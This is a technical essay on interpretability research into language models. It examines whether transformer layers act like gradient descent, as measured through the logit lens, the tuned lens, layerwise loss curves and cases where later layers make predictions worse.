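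In the larger Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions, which dominate the covariance of the hidden states from there on. This finding is about states, and the baseline changes only if updates and gradients are both concentrated in the same dimensions. The early-exit gradient may well avoid the outlier dimensions, because it is perpendicular to the state. This follows from the normalisation in the readout, which removes the state's length, so stretching the state leaves the loss unchanged. The size of the error in the baseline is unknown without the actual vectors.

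Shuffled data would give a better baseline. An experimenter could take the update from one sequence and the gradient from another, at the same layer and positions. The shuffled pairs would keep any outlier dimensions and constant offsets, and lose only the match between an update and its own text. The average dot product splits accordingly:

$$\mathbb{E}[F\cdot g] = \mathbb{E}[F]\cdot\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}\big[(F-\mathbb{E}[F])\cdot(g-\mathbb{E}[g])\big].$$

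Shuffled pairs estimate the first term on the right, the contribution of constant offsets. The difference between real and shuffled pairs estimates the second term, which depends on the text. If the shuffled cosines were nearly as negative as the real ones, most of the Pythia effect would come from constant offsets.

### How much descent a cosine of 0.05 allows

The largest cosine with the gradient in the data, by magnitude, is −0.05. At that value, the update points 87 degrees away from steepest descent, and only 0.25% of its squared length lies along the gradient.

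This percentage also limits how much the loss can fall. Let $c$ be the size of the cosine, $s$ the length of the update, $G$ the length of the gradient and $\kappa$ the curvature of the loss along the update. For the early-exit loss, a second-order expansion gives

$$E(h_{i+1}) - E(h_i) \approx -c\,s\,G + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2.$$

The loss falls only if $s$ is below $2cG/\kappa$, and the largest possible fall is $c^2G^2/(2\kappa)$. If the curvature is the same in every direction, an update with a cosine of −0.05 can be only 1/20 as long as a steepest-descent step before it raises the loss. At its best length, it lowers the loss 1/400 as much as the best steepest-descent step.

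*Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on speeding up language models, reports that in the OPT family of transformers the update is much shorter than the hidden state it is added to, except in the first layer, where the update is longer. The first-order expansion is therefore more believable after the first layer, as it was in the ResNets with large early updates. But a few outlier dimensions can account for most of a state's length while having little influence on the output scores, so a relatively short update may still be too large for the expansion to hold. The GPT-2 result is more direct evidence that the updates were short enough on average, because the average early-exit loss fell at nearly every layer.

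The other 99.75% of the update can carry information for later blocks or for other positions in the text, and it can correct for curvature, as in the stretched-bowl example. A small component along the gradient can matter too. When Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on malicious answers with neutral prompts added, the downhill direction had an average cosine of only 0.0145 with the "evil" persona vector. Forcing the sign of this component during training changed how strongly the model acquired the trait. But fine-tuning accumulates its effect over many steps, while a forward pass through Pythia has only 32 updates.

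### Descent without the next token

Another possible explanation for a small cosine is more favourable to the descent view. A block has no access to the next token, so at best it can follow the gradient averaged over the tokens that might come next.

Suppose a language has only two tokens, A and B, and in a certain context A comes next 70% of the time. The hidden state is a single number $s$, and the decoded probability of A is $p = \sigma(s)$. The gradient of the early-exit loss is $p - 1$ when A comes next and $p$ when B does, so its average is $p - 0.7$.

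If the state starts at 0, then $p$ is one half, the loss is 0.693 and the average gradient is −0.2. The block's best update raises $s$ to 0.847, which makes $p$ equal to 0.7 and lowers the average loss to 0.611. The loss falls to 0.357 when A comes next, but even this best update raises it to 1.204 the 30% of the time that B comes next.

Now suppose an experimenter measures the cosine over a long sequence of such contexts, using the tokens that actually came next. Even when the block moves exactly against the average gradient, the measured cosine depends on how good the prediction already is:

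| Decoded probability of A | Average gradient | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| 0.68 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0 | undefined |

At a probability of 0.68, the block performs perfect steepest descent on the average loss, yet the measured cosine is −0.04, which is within Pythia's range. The gradients at individual tokens are still large, but they nearly cancel, so any block could predict only a small part of them.

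For the early-exit loss, this explanation works best in late layers, where the decoded prediction is already close to the final one. In early layers, the decoded prediction is usually far from the final one, so the average gradient should be large compared with the variation from token to token, and steepest descent should produce a large cosine. Pythia's cosines are small at every layer, so if they are early-exit cosines, the early layers are far from steepest descent even by this fairer standard.

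If the cosines are final-loss cosines, the explanation covers every layer. If the model's final probabilities exactly matched how often each token follows each context, the final-loss gradient at every hidden state would average zero over the possible continuations, and so would its dot product with any update. Pythia's predictions are not perfect, so the average can differ slightly from zero. Consistently negative final-loss cosines would indicate improvements that training had not yet made.

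An experimenter could test this explanation for the early-exit gradient. In the formula for the gradient at the readout, they would replace the correct token's output row with an average of all the rows, weighted by the model's final probabilities. This would estimate the average gradient without using the actual next token. If the cosines with this estimate were close to −1, the updates would be close to steepest descent towards the model's own final prediction. If they stayed near −0.05, the unpredictability of text would have little to do with their small size.

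*Reconsidering the Past* (2021) uses the actual next token to correct a model's stored hidden states. A procedure outside the model computes the loss on that token and moves the states one step against the gradient. To keep the test fair, the method scores each prediction using the states from before the correction, so the correction can help only with later tokens.

### Preconditioned descent

Someone who wants to keep the descent view could suggest that the layers perform preconditioned gradient descent. This kind of descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix $M$ before taking the step, so that

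$$F = -Mg.$$

The matrix $M$ must be positive definite, meaning it is symmetric and $x\cdot Mx$ is positive for every nonzero vector $x$. Optimisers use such matrices to take longer steps in some directions than in others.

Without further restrictions, the suggestion adds nothing to the half-space condition. If $F = -Mg$, then $F\cdot g = -g\cdot Mg$, which is negative. Conversely, for any update with a negative dot product, the matrix

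$$M = \frac{FF^\top}{-F\cdot g} + I - \frac{gg^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

is positive definite and satisfies $F = -Mg$. For example, the gradient (1, 0) and the update (−0.05, 1) are nearly perpendicular, and the formula gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & -1 \\ -1 & 21 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every update in the Pythia data that has a negative cosine with the loss gradient therefore counts as "preconditioned descent" for some matrix. One can always choose a different matrix afterwards to fit each update, even when the block looks up a stored fact and computes no gradient.

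The claim rules out more if it limits the matrix $M$, for example by capping how unevenly $M$ can stretch different directions. If the largest stretch is $r$ times the smallest, the cosine between $g$ and $Mg$ has a magnitude of at least $2\sqrt{r}/(r+1)$. A cosine of 0.05 therefore requires $r$ to be at least about 1,600. That is extreme for an arbitrary rescaling, but it could be reasonable if the loss surface were equally uneven.

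The condition is much stricter for a diagonal matrix, the kind many common optimisers use. Such a matrix only rescales entries by positive factors, so each entry of the update must have the opposite sign to the matching entry of the gradient. If the entries are roughly Gaussian, a cosine of −0.05 means that only 51.6% of them have opposite signs.

One could also require a layer to use the same matrix for every input. Its updates would then be a fixed linear function of the gradient, and an experimenter could fit that function on some texts and test it on others. The test should use the estimated average gradient, because the actual gradient depends on the next token, which no block has access to.

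### The gradient before and after a block

Belrose and colleagues take the gradient at the state that enters the block. For the final loss, taking it at the state that leaves the block instead removes the effect on average.

A block usually ends with a linear map. It computes some activations $a$ and multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$, so that $F_i = Wa$. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the final loss at the state that leaves the block, $\nabla C_{i+1}(h_{i+1})$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $g^+a^\top$, added up over the positions in the sequence. At a stationary point of training, the average of this gradient over the data is zero. The average dot product of the update with $g^+$ is then

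$$\mathbb{E}[F_i\cdot g^+] = \mathbb{E}[(Wa)\cdot g^+] = \big\langle W,\; \mathbb{E}[g^+a^\top]\big\rangle = 0,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results.

Training could make a block's update 1% longer by making $W$ 1% larger. At a stationary point, no small change to $W$ improves the average loss, so a slightly longer update cannot improve it either. In the two-token example, the average gradient was −0.2 before the block's best move and zero after it. The same thing happens when gradient descent follows a line until the loss stops falling.

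A transformer block contains two such maps, one for attention and one for the feed-forward network. The result holds for each map at the point where its output is added to the state. Pythia adds both outputs at the same point, so the result holds for the block's whole update.

The gradient at the state that enters the block has an additional term. If $J$ is the matrix that describes how the block's update responds to small changes in its input, then

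$$\nabla C_i(h_i) = g^+ + J^\top g^+,$$

and at a stationary point the average dot product of the update with this gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(JF_i)\cdot g^+]$. The vector $JF_i$ is approximately the change in the block's output when its own update has already been added to its input. This sharpens the earlier thought experiment of running a block twice. To first order, a second pass that merely added the same update again would gain nothing on average. Any gain must come from the difference between the second pass's output and the first's.

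That constraint doesn't apply to the early-exit gradient at the incoming state, because training on the final loss does not act on the early-exit loss directly. The average dot product with that gradient can be strongly negative, even at a stationary point.

Real training stops before it reaches an exact stationary point, and a penalty on large weights pushes the average dot product after the block slightly below zero. The result also concerns dot products, whereas Belrose and colleagues report cosines. It still helps narrow down which gradient they measured. If 95% of sequences have a negative dot product and the average is zero, the positive dot products must be nineteen times as large on average as the negative ones. Such an imbalance is unlikely to hold at all 32 layers, so the published figures are hard to reconcile with a final-loss gradient taken just after each block. They are compatible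 with the early-exit gradient and with the final-loss gradient at the block's input, but only the early-exit gradient would make the Pythia result evidence that the decoded prediction improves from layer to layer.

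## How the loss of decoded predictions changes from layer to layer in language models

Gradients show only indirectly whether a language model's predictions improve with depth. A more direct test is to decode the hidden state after each block and measure the average loss of the decoded predictions. How this loss changes from block to block depends on the decoder, and the more accurate of the two common decoders gives weaker evidence of descent.

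### Probes on image classifiers

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) developed the method on image classifiers. They kept a network's weights fixed and trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the features at each depth. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' error on validation images fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the sixteenth. The error rose at only one of the fifteen steps between blocks, from 76% to 77%.

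Part of this fall in error may come from later probes having more inputs. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, so each probe had one input per channel, with 256 in the first stage and 2,048 in the last. But the number of inputs is constant within a stage, and the error still fell from 77% to 51% in the third stage and from 41% to 31% in the fourth.

Probe error also fell with depth in networks without residual connections. It fell almost as steadily in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, and at nearly every step in a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. The Taylor argument doesn't apply to these networks, because their layers don't add updates to a running state. Even before training, probe error in the digit network fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Random nonlinear features made the digits easier for a linear classifier to separate, so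 probe error can fall with depth in a network that has never been trained to reduce a loss.

Alain and Bengio attribute the trend to layers putting information about the image's class into a form that a linear classifier can use. A layer can't add to the class information in its input, according to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

In a language model, the inequality applies to the states at all positions together, but the state at a single position can gain information because attention brings it in from earlier tokens. Before the first block, that state encodes only the current token and perhaps its position, so no decoder can do much better than guess the next token from the current one. Decoded predictions should therefore improve somewhat with depth once attention supplies context.

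### The logit lens and its failures

The logit lens needs no training, because it uses the model's own readout. As a formula, with $W_U$ for the output matrix:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_i) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_i]\,W_U.$$

The early-exit loss $E(h_i)$ is the loss of the prediction decoded from $h_i$. Belrose and colleagues credit this decoding method to the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that the decoded distributions in GPT-2 converge on the final one with only minor reversals.

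In other models, the logit lens often decodes poorly. It failed to extract useful predictions from the GPT-Neo models, and including the last transformer layer in the decoder only partly helped. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top decoded token at more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read, which is rarely a plausible next token.

Belrose and colleagues also found a systematic bias. They averaged the decoded probabilities over all positions in a sample of text, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and compared the two averages using the KL divergence,

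$$D(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

This measure is the average extra loss, in bits, from predicting with $q$ when the tokens follow $p$, and it is zero if the distributions match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the logit lens typically gave the model's likely tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability. The same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is only 0.0068 bits.

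Such a bias makes the early-exit loss hard to interpret, because a later block could lower the loss steeply by adding the same vector at every token. A constant offset of this kind may also explain part of the Pythia cosines.

Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased sequence of predictions can't represent a belief that the model updates on new evidence. If each decoded prediction were the best forecast from the evidence so far, nobody could predict which way the average forecast would move. The logit lens's predictions are biased, so an observer who knows the bias can make money by betting on tokens that are given too little probability.

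They suggest two causes. The updates of the skipped blocks may have a nonzero average, a constant offset that the model relies on and the logit lens leaves out. The layers may also represent the same feature differently. A few dimensions with very high variance are spread unevenly over the layers, and the covariance of the states often changes sharply at the last layer.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both causes with an affine map for each layer, consisting of a square matrix $A_i$ and a vector $b_i$:

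$$\text{TunedLens}_i(h_i) = \text{LogitLens}(A_i h_i + b_i).$$

Belrose and colleagues chose $A_i$ and $b_i$ to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the decoded one. Training towards the final distribution instead of the actual next token discourages the decoder from learning things about the text that the model hasn't learned. They started each map at the identity, where the tuned lens and the logit lens are the same, and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

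They tested the method on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM, using about 16 million tokens of validation text per model. They report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of 2.08, the loss from guessing evenly among eight tokens.

In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity curves varied less between independently trained models. It also did much better than the logit lens in the other model families. In BLOOM 560M, it did better whether or not the decoder included the last transformer layer.

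Belrose and colleagues say the predictions strongly tend to converge smoothly on the final output, with lower perplexity at each successive layer. They plot the curves but don't report how much perplexity falls at each layer, so it is difficult to tell a steady improvement from one concentrated in a few layers.

A decoder might predict well from features that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this in Pythia 410M. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens's output, then replaced the model's value along each direction with its average over the data. At layer 18, directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's final output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. None of the directions they found was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

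A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, tested whether changing the state at a layer shifts the decoded and final predictions in the same direction. It replaced the state's values along the layer's ten most influential directions with values from a different text. The decoded prediction changed in a similar way to the final prediction. The similarity was greater at later layers, and somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

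These experiments are good evidence that the tuned lens reads features the model uses. They don't show that the blocks' function is to improve the decoded prediction, because a feature can affect the output in many ways besides contributing to an intermediate prediction of the next token.

### One loss surface or one for each layer

Layers can only descend a loss if it is the same function of the state at every layer. The logit lens meets this condition because it uses the same $E$ throughout, but it can be a poor measure of what the state encodes. The tuned lens measures this better, but it uses a different function at each layer.

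Let $T_i(h)$ be the loss when layer $i$'s tuned lens decodes a state $h$. The tuned-lens curve plots the averages of $T_0(h_0)$, $T_1(h_1)$, $T_2(h_2)$ and so on, each from a different loss surface. This matters because some updates make no difference to the curve. Suppose a block's entire effect is an invertible affine map,

$$h_{i+1} = Bh_i + c,$$

so that its update is $F_i(h_i) = (B - I)h_i + c$. For any decoder $(A, b)$ at layer $i$, the decoder

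$$A' = AB^{-1}, \qquad b' = b - AB^{-1}c$$

at layer $i+1$ gives exactly the same predictions, because $A'h_{i+1} + b' = Ah_i + b$. The same construction works in reverse. The two layers therefore have the same set of possible predictions and the same lowest possible tuned-lens loss, no matter how the update is oriented relative to any gradient.

If $B$ is not invertible, the block destroys information and the lowest possible tuned-lens loss stays the same or rises. An affine update can therefore never lower it. Any fall must come from nonlinear processing of the state or from information brought in from other positions. The curve tracks how much of the final prediction has become newly available to an affine decoder.

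Two small examples show how much the lenses can differ. Suppose the state is a single number $s$, the readout gives token A probability $\sigma(s)$ and token B probability $1-\sigma(s)$, and the model's final predictions match the true frequencies.

- **Shift.** Two contexts are equally common. In one, $s = 3$ and A follows 90% of the time. In the other, $s = 1$ and B follows 90% of the time. The block subtracts 2 from both states.
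- **Fold.** Three contexts are equally common, with $s = -1$, $0$ and $1$. A always follows in the outer two, and B always follows in the middle one. The block moves the middle state from 0 to 3 and leaves the others alone.

| Update | Logit-lens loss | Best tuned-lens loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.78 → 0.41 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Fold | 0.77 → 1.56 | 0.64 → 0 |

The shift points down the average gradient of the early-exit loss in both contexts, but the tuned-lens loss doesn't change, because the decoder could already have subtracted the 2. The fold moves the one state it affects up the gradient and doubles the early-exit loss. But it also puts the B context on the far side of both A contexts, so a single threshold can separate B from A and the tuned-lens loss falls to zero.

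There is a way to get a fixed surface and a good decoder at the same time. One can fit the tuned lens at layer $i$ and use that same decoder on the states before and after the block. The change in its loss is

$$T_i(h_{i+1}) - T_i(h_i) = \big[T_i(h_{i+1}) - T_{i+1}(h_{i+1})\big] - \big[T_i(h_i) - T_{i+1}(h_{i+1})\big].$$

The first bracket is the extra loss from using one layer's decoder on another layer, which Belrose and colleagues call the transfer penalty. The second bracket is the fall in the tuned-lens curve. If the curve falls by 0.10 and the penalty is 0.04, the block lowers the loss on the fixed surface by 0.06. If the curve still falls by 0.10 but the penalty is 0.15, the block raises that loss by 0.05.

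Belrose and colleagues found low transfer penalties in Pythia 12B, especially between nearby layers. Neighbouring layers therefore have similar loss surfaces, which favours the descent view. But the loss also falls only slightly from one layer to the next, and the paper doesn't compare this fall with the transfer penalty. That comparison would need only the existing decoders, and it would test descent much better than either measurement alone.

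### Does training a decoder force the curve to fall?

Fitting a new decoder at each layer makes the loss curve more likely to fall. If the fitting is perfect, the decoder fitted at layer $i+1$ can't have a higher loss at that layer, on the data used for fitting, than the decoder fitted at layer $i$, so the transfer penalty is never negative. From layer $i$ to layer $i+1$, the loss with refitting therefore falls at least as much as the loss with layer $i$'s decoder used at both layers, and it may fall even when the loss without refitting rises.

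The tuned-lens loss doesn't have to fall at every layer, however. A block with the update $F_i(h_i) = -h_i$ would set the state to zero, so any decoder would predict the same distribution at every position and the loss would rise sharply.

Alain and Bengio built a less artificial case. They took a network of 128 fully connected layers, too deep to train normally on handwritten digits, and made it trainable by adding a connection that skipped the first half. Probes in the skipped half showed that no useful signal was passing through it, although its weights were not zero. Training probes on those layers did not create the appearance of improvement where the layers had made none.

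The measured curve depends on how well the decoder was trained as well as on the state, so imperfect fitting can also distort it in either direction. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new output matrix for each layer, as Alain and Bengio did, took longer than learning the affine map and often led to higher perplexity, even though a new matrix can express nearly everything the affine map can. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) raises the concern that frequent tokens dominate training on the KL divergence, so a tuned lens might decode common tokens well and rare ones badly.

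### He and Su's law

The most striking claim of regularity comes from He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They report that every layer improves the prediction by about the same factor. They fit a linear regression from the hidden state to the next token at each layer, and measure the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained:

$$\text{PR}_l = \frac{\sum (x - \hat{x}_l)^2}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}.$$

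Here $x$ is the next token, $\hat{x}_l$ is the regression's prediction from layer $l$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average. The law is $\text{PR}_l \approx \rho^{\,l-1}\,\text{PR}_1$ for some ratio $\rho$ below 1, so the logarithm of PR decreases linearly with $l$.

He and Su tested GPT-1, GPT-2, three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B, several phi models, RWKV and Mamba. In every model, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of PR was below −0.98. This pattern emerged during training. In Pythia-1B, it was absent at the start, when PR could even rise with depth, and became clear after about 8,000 of the 143,000 steps. The pattern was noisy in BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in masked words, and absent in T5, an encoder-decoder model, even on T5's own training task.

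The measure is odd because the $x$ in the regression is the token's index, its number in the model's vocabulary list. If the next token is equally likely to be number 300 or number 40,300, the best prediction by this measure is 20,300, an unrelated token. A model could assign the correct probability to both candidates and still have a large error.

Most of these vocabularies come from byte pair encoding, which builds longer tokens by merging the most frequent pairs first, so common tokens tend to have low indices. PR therefore probably measures, in large part, how well a linear function of the state predicts the rarity of the next token. When He and Su shuffled the vocabulary, PR still tended to fall with depth, but the law was no longer clear. The law was also unclear when they replaced PR with a standard measure of how well the states separate by next token.

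The choice of data also makes the law look more regular than it is. Unless they stated otherwise, He and Su used whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation for each model. When they used RedPajama for each of four models, PR still fell, but the law was again unclear.

Even a genuine correlation of −0.99 doesn't show that every layer contributes equally. A twelve-layer model would also have a correlation of −0.99 if every second layer contributed nothing and the others each lowered the logarithm of PR by the same amount. The logarithm would then fall in steps that stay close to a straight line.

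Nor can the data for GPT-1 distinguish equal factors from equal amounts. Its ratio is 0.993, and twelve layers have eleven steps between them, so the unexplained variance falls by only about 7% in total:

$$0.993^{11} \approx 0.926.$$

When the measure falls by only 7%, an exponential curve is almost a straight line. Halfway through the model, the two differ by less than 0.1% of the starting value. A 7% fall in this measure is also too small to support He and Su's conclusion that a model has achieved half of its predictive ability by its middle layer.

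He and Su refit the regression at every layer, so an invertible affine update can change PR only through the normalisation they apply first in most models. Such an update also leaves the best tuned-lens loss unchanged. When they used the states to predict the current token or the one before it, PR tended to rise with depth. This is further evidence that refitting doesn't force a curve to fall, and it shows that the states lose easily readable information about the current and previous tokens as they gain it about the next one.

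### Recurrent and newer models

The fall in tuned-lens loss with depth doesn't depend on attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV-v4 3B. These recurrent language models carry a compressed memory from token to token instead of using attention, but their blocks add updates to a hidden state, as a transformer's do. The perplexity of the decoded predictions fell at every layer in both architectures.

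The logit lens gave much higher perplexity in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens (weight tying), so decoding an early state mostly returns the input token. The first blocks can greatly lower the loss of the decoded predictions just by removing that token's vector from the state, before they have predicted anything.

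Weight tying also seems to affect the tuned lens. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the KL divergence between the tuned lens and the model's final output was about 9.2 bits in the tied version and 7.0 bits in the untied one, and the gap narrowed over the following layers. They also compared the tied Qwen3-4B with the untied Qwen3-8B, and they report that tied models have systematically higher divergence in the early layers. The models in each pair also differ in training data or size, so tying may not account for the whole gap. Either way, a curve's starting height depends partly on the embedding, and a large total fall doesn't necessarily mean that the blocks did more.

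Curves of KL divergence from the final output need more caution than perplexity curves. The divergence is zero at the final output by definition, so any curve that starts above zero must eventually fall, and only its path in between is informative.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, the divergence stays level or falls slightly through much of the network, then drops more clearly in later layers. This is compatible with a falling average, but not with equal progress at each layer.

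*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies tuned lenses to Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Gemma 4 as they read sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes with known next-token probabilities. These probabilities are a better target for the decoded predictions than the model's own output. Divergence from them measures only avoidable error, without the noise from whichever token happened to come next. It also doesn't have to reach zero at the last layer, as divergence from the model's own output does, so the measure doesn't guarantee a fall with depth. However, the sequences are artificial, and a model may process ordinary text differently.

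*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used tuned lenses on models including Llama-3-8B to track the probability of the token that the model finally predicts, which can rise without the loss falling. This probability rose sharply partway through the network, at similar depths whether the final answer was right or wrong. When the answer is wrong, the rise leaves less probability for the correct token, so the loss on that question can go up while the average loss over all text goes down.

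## Inputs on which later layers make the prediction worse

Average loss can fall from one layer to the next while most individual predictions get worse. Suppose a block changes the decoded predictions at ten tokens. At three of them, the correct token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which lowers the loss from 2.30 to 0.69. At the other seven, it drops from 0.6 to 0.4, which raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.92. The average loss still falls from 1.05 to 0.85.

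Curves of average loss therefore don't show how often later layers make the prediction worse. To find out, researchers have tracked predictions from layer to layer on particular kinds of input.

### Image classifiers that are right early and wrong at the end

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, say a network is "overthinking" when it reaches the correct answer before its last layer. The remaining layers waste computation if the final answer is also correct, and make the prediction worse if the final answer is wrong. They attached six small classifiers to each of four image networks, at about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. In one version of the method, they froze the original weights and trained only the added classifiers, which left the network's own predictions unchanged.

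At least one added classifier was right and the final classifier was wrong on 4% of test images in CIFAR-10, 13% in CIFAR-100 and 14% in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. These images accounted for up to half of a network's errors.

These figures cover only the predictions that later layers made worse. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, we can also estimate from the published numbers how many predictions later layers corrected. The first added classifier was right on 24% of the images, and the final classifier got an eighth of those wrong (3% of all images). The final classifier was right on 59% of all images, so 38% went from wrong at the first classifier to right at the final one, about thirteen for every one that went from right to wrong.

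The count also includes answers that were correct by chance. If an image fits several classes about equally well, the leading class can change arbitrarily from one classifier to the next. If six classifiers each had an independent 30% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct for 88% of such images. Chance probably plays a part, because the early correct answers that the network later lost had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers.

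In the two residual networks, accuracy was still rising near the end of the network. On Tiny ImageNet with frozen weights, the best added classifier reached 50.1% in ResNet-56 and 54.6% in a wide ResNet, compared with 53.9% and 60.3% for the networks' own outputs. In VGG-16, the last added classifier was slightly more accurate than the network's output (59.3% versus 58.6%), but VGG-16 has no residual connections, so this result is only weak evidence about residual updates.

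### Common words first

In language models, the predictions decoded from the earliest layers are mostly very common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* uses the tuned lens to track the top predicted token across the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but about a third of the final predictions.

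Later layers replaced most of these early predictions. By the last layer, about 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most frequent tokens had changed, as had almost all of those outside the hundred most frequent.

These rates compare early predictions with the model's final prediction, not with the word that came next, so a revision can be a mistake. Suppose an early layer gives "the" a probability of 5%, roughly its overall frequency, and later layers cut this to 0.1% because the context seems to call for a noun. If the next word is "the", the later layers have raised the loss from 3.0 to 6.9. Revisions like this can still lower the loss on average.

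The early preference for common words might come from the tuned lens rather than the model. To check, the researchers retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on its training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most common top prediction in early layers. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but it tests only one word. With the logit lens, by contrast, rarer tokens dominate the early layers.

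A well-fitted decoder would behave this way even if the state contained no information about the context. Its best prediction would then be the model's average output, whose top token is always a common one. The early predictions may therefore show only how little information about the context an affine decoder can extract from the state, and need not be guesses that the model later corrects.

### Confident wrong answers

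On a multiple-choice question, an early decoded prediction can't be much better than chance, so a confident wrong answer at the end usually means the loss has gone up. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* covered five models and eleven datasets, and found that wrong answers gained confidence at about the same layers as right ones.

Suppose there are four options and the probability of a wrong one rises from 0.25 to 0.70. If the other three share the rest equally, the correct option's probability drops to 0.10 and the loss rises from 1.39 to 2.30. The study doesn't plot the correct option separately when the answer is wrong, so the average rise in loss is unknown.

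The models settled on wrong answers slightly later than on right ones. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 97% of model-dataset combinations, but below 0.3 in 80% of them. The layers that produce a confident answer therefore work in much the same way whether they improve the prediction or make it worse.

### Answers that pass through English

The top token in a decoded prediction can be wrong for many layers without the loss rising. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found this pattern in Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. Their prompts had one obvious next word. One task gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate.

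Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent. In the 80-layer version of Llama 2, the translation went through three phases:

- **Layers 1–40:** The decoded prediction was spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, and neither word had a noticeable probability.
- **Layers 41–70:** The English word ("flower") dominated.
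- **Layers 71–80:** The Chinese word took over.

The same pattern appeared when the model had to fill in a missing word. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese token rose alongside that of the English one.

While English dominated, the probability of the Chinese word grew slowly. Suppose it grew from 1 in 32,000, its probability if every token in Llama 2's vocabulary were equally likely, to 1 in 100 while "flower" reached 50%. The loss would fall from 10.4 to 4.6, even though the model would give the wrong answer if it stopped at that layer. The averages show no general rise in loss, but they don't rule out a rise on individual prompts.

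The English phase does count against steepest descent. Once "flower" has a probability of 50%, a step down the early-exit gradient includes a large move away from its output row. A block that raises "flower" further moves opposite to that part of the step, though it can still help the Chinese word if the two output rows have a component in common. Wendler and colleagues similarly suggest that the middle layers represent a concept that happens to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, and that the last layers turn it into a word of the required language.

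The study did not use the tuned lens because its training would have hidden the effect. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it could learn to map a state that resembles "flower" directly to the Chinese word.

### Components that lower the leading token

Some parts of a language model regularly lower the score of the token currently ranked highest, even when that token is correct. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such part, an attention head in GPT-2 Small. Attention heads are the units within an attention layer that each move information from earlier positions to the current one.

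When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's score at the output. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again. Lowering the score of "love" leaves more probability for "war".

To test this account, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except attend to strongly predicted tokens and lower their scores. The reduced head kept 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence on web text. The full head lowers the average loss by only around 0.01, on a loss of about 3. Half of this benefit comes from 5% of tokens.

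Earlier researchers had found that the same head can raise the loss. In a sentence like "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave a drink to", the next word should be "John". Other heads copy "John" to the output, but this one makes it less likely.

Both results make sense if the earlier layers are too confident in copied tokens. Suppose they give a copied token a probability of 0.8 in situations where it is correct only 60% of the time, and the head lowers this to 0.6:

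| Next token | How often | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copied token | 60% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Another token | 40% | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The head makes the prediction worse 60% of the time but lowers the average loss. When it makes the prediction worse, its update also points up the loss gradient computed from the actual next token. But the average dot product between the update and this gradient is negative, so heads like this one could contribute to negative sequence cosines like Pythia's.

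*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes individual neurons in the feed-forward networks that also adjust confidence. Token frequency neurons change how closely the output matches the overall frequencies of tokens. Models' outputs tend to be closer to those frequencies when confidence is low, so moving the output towards them is one way to lower confidence.

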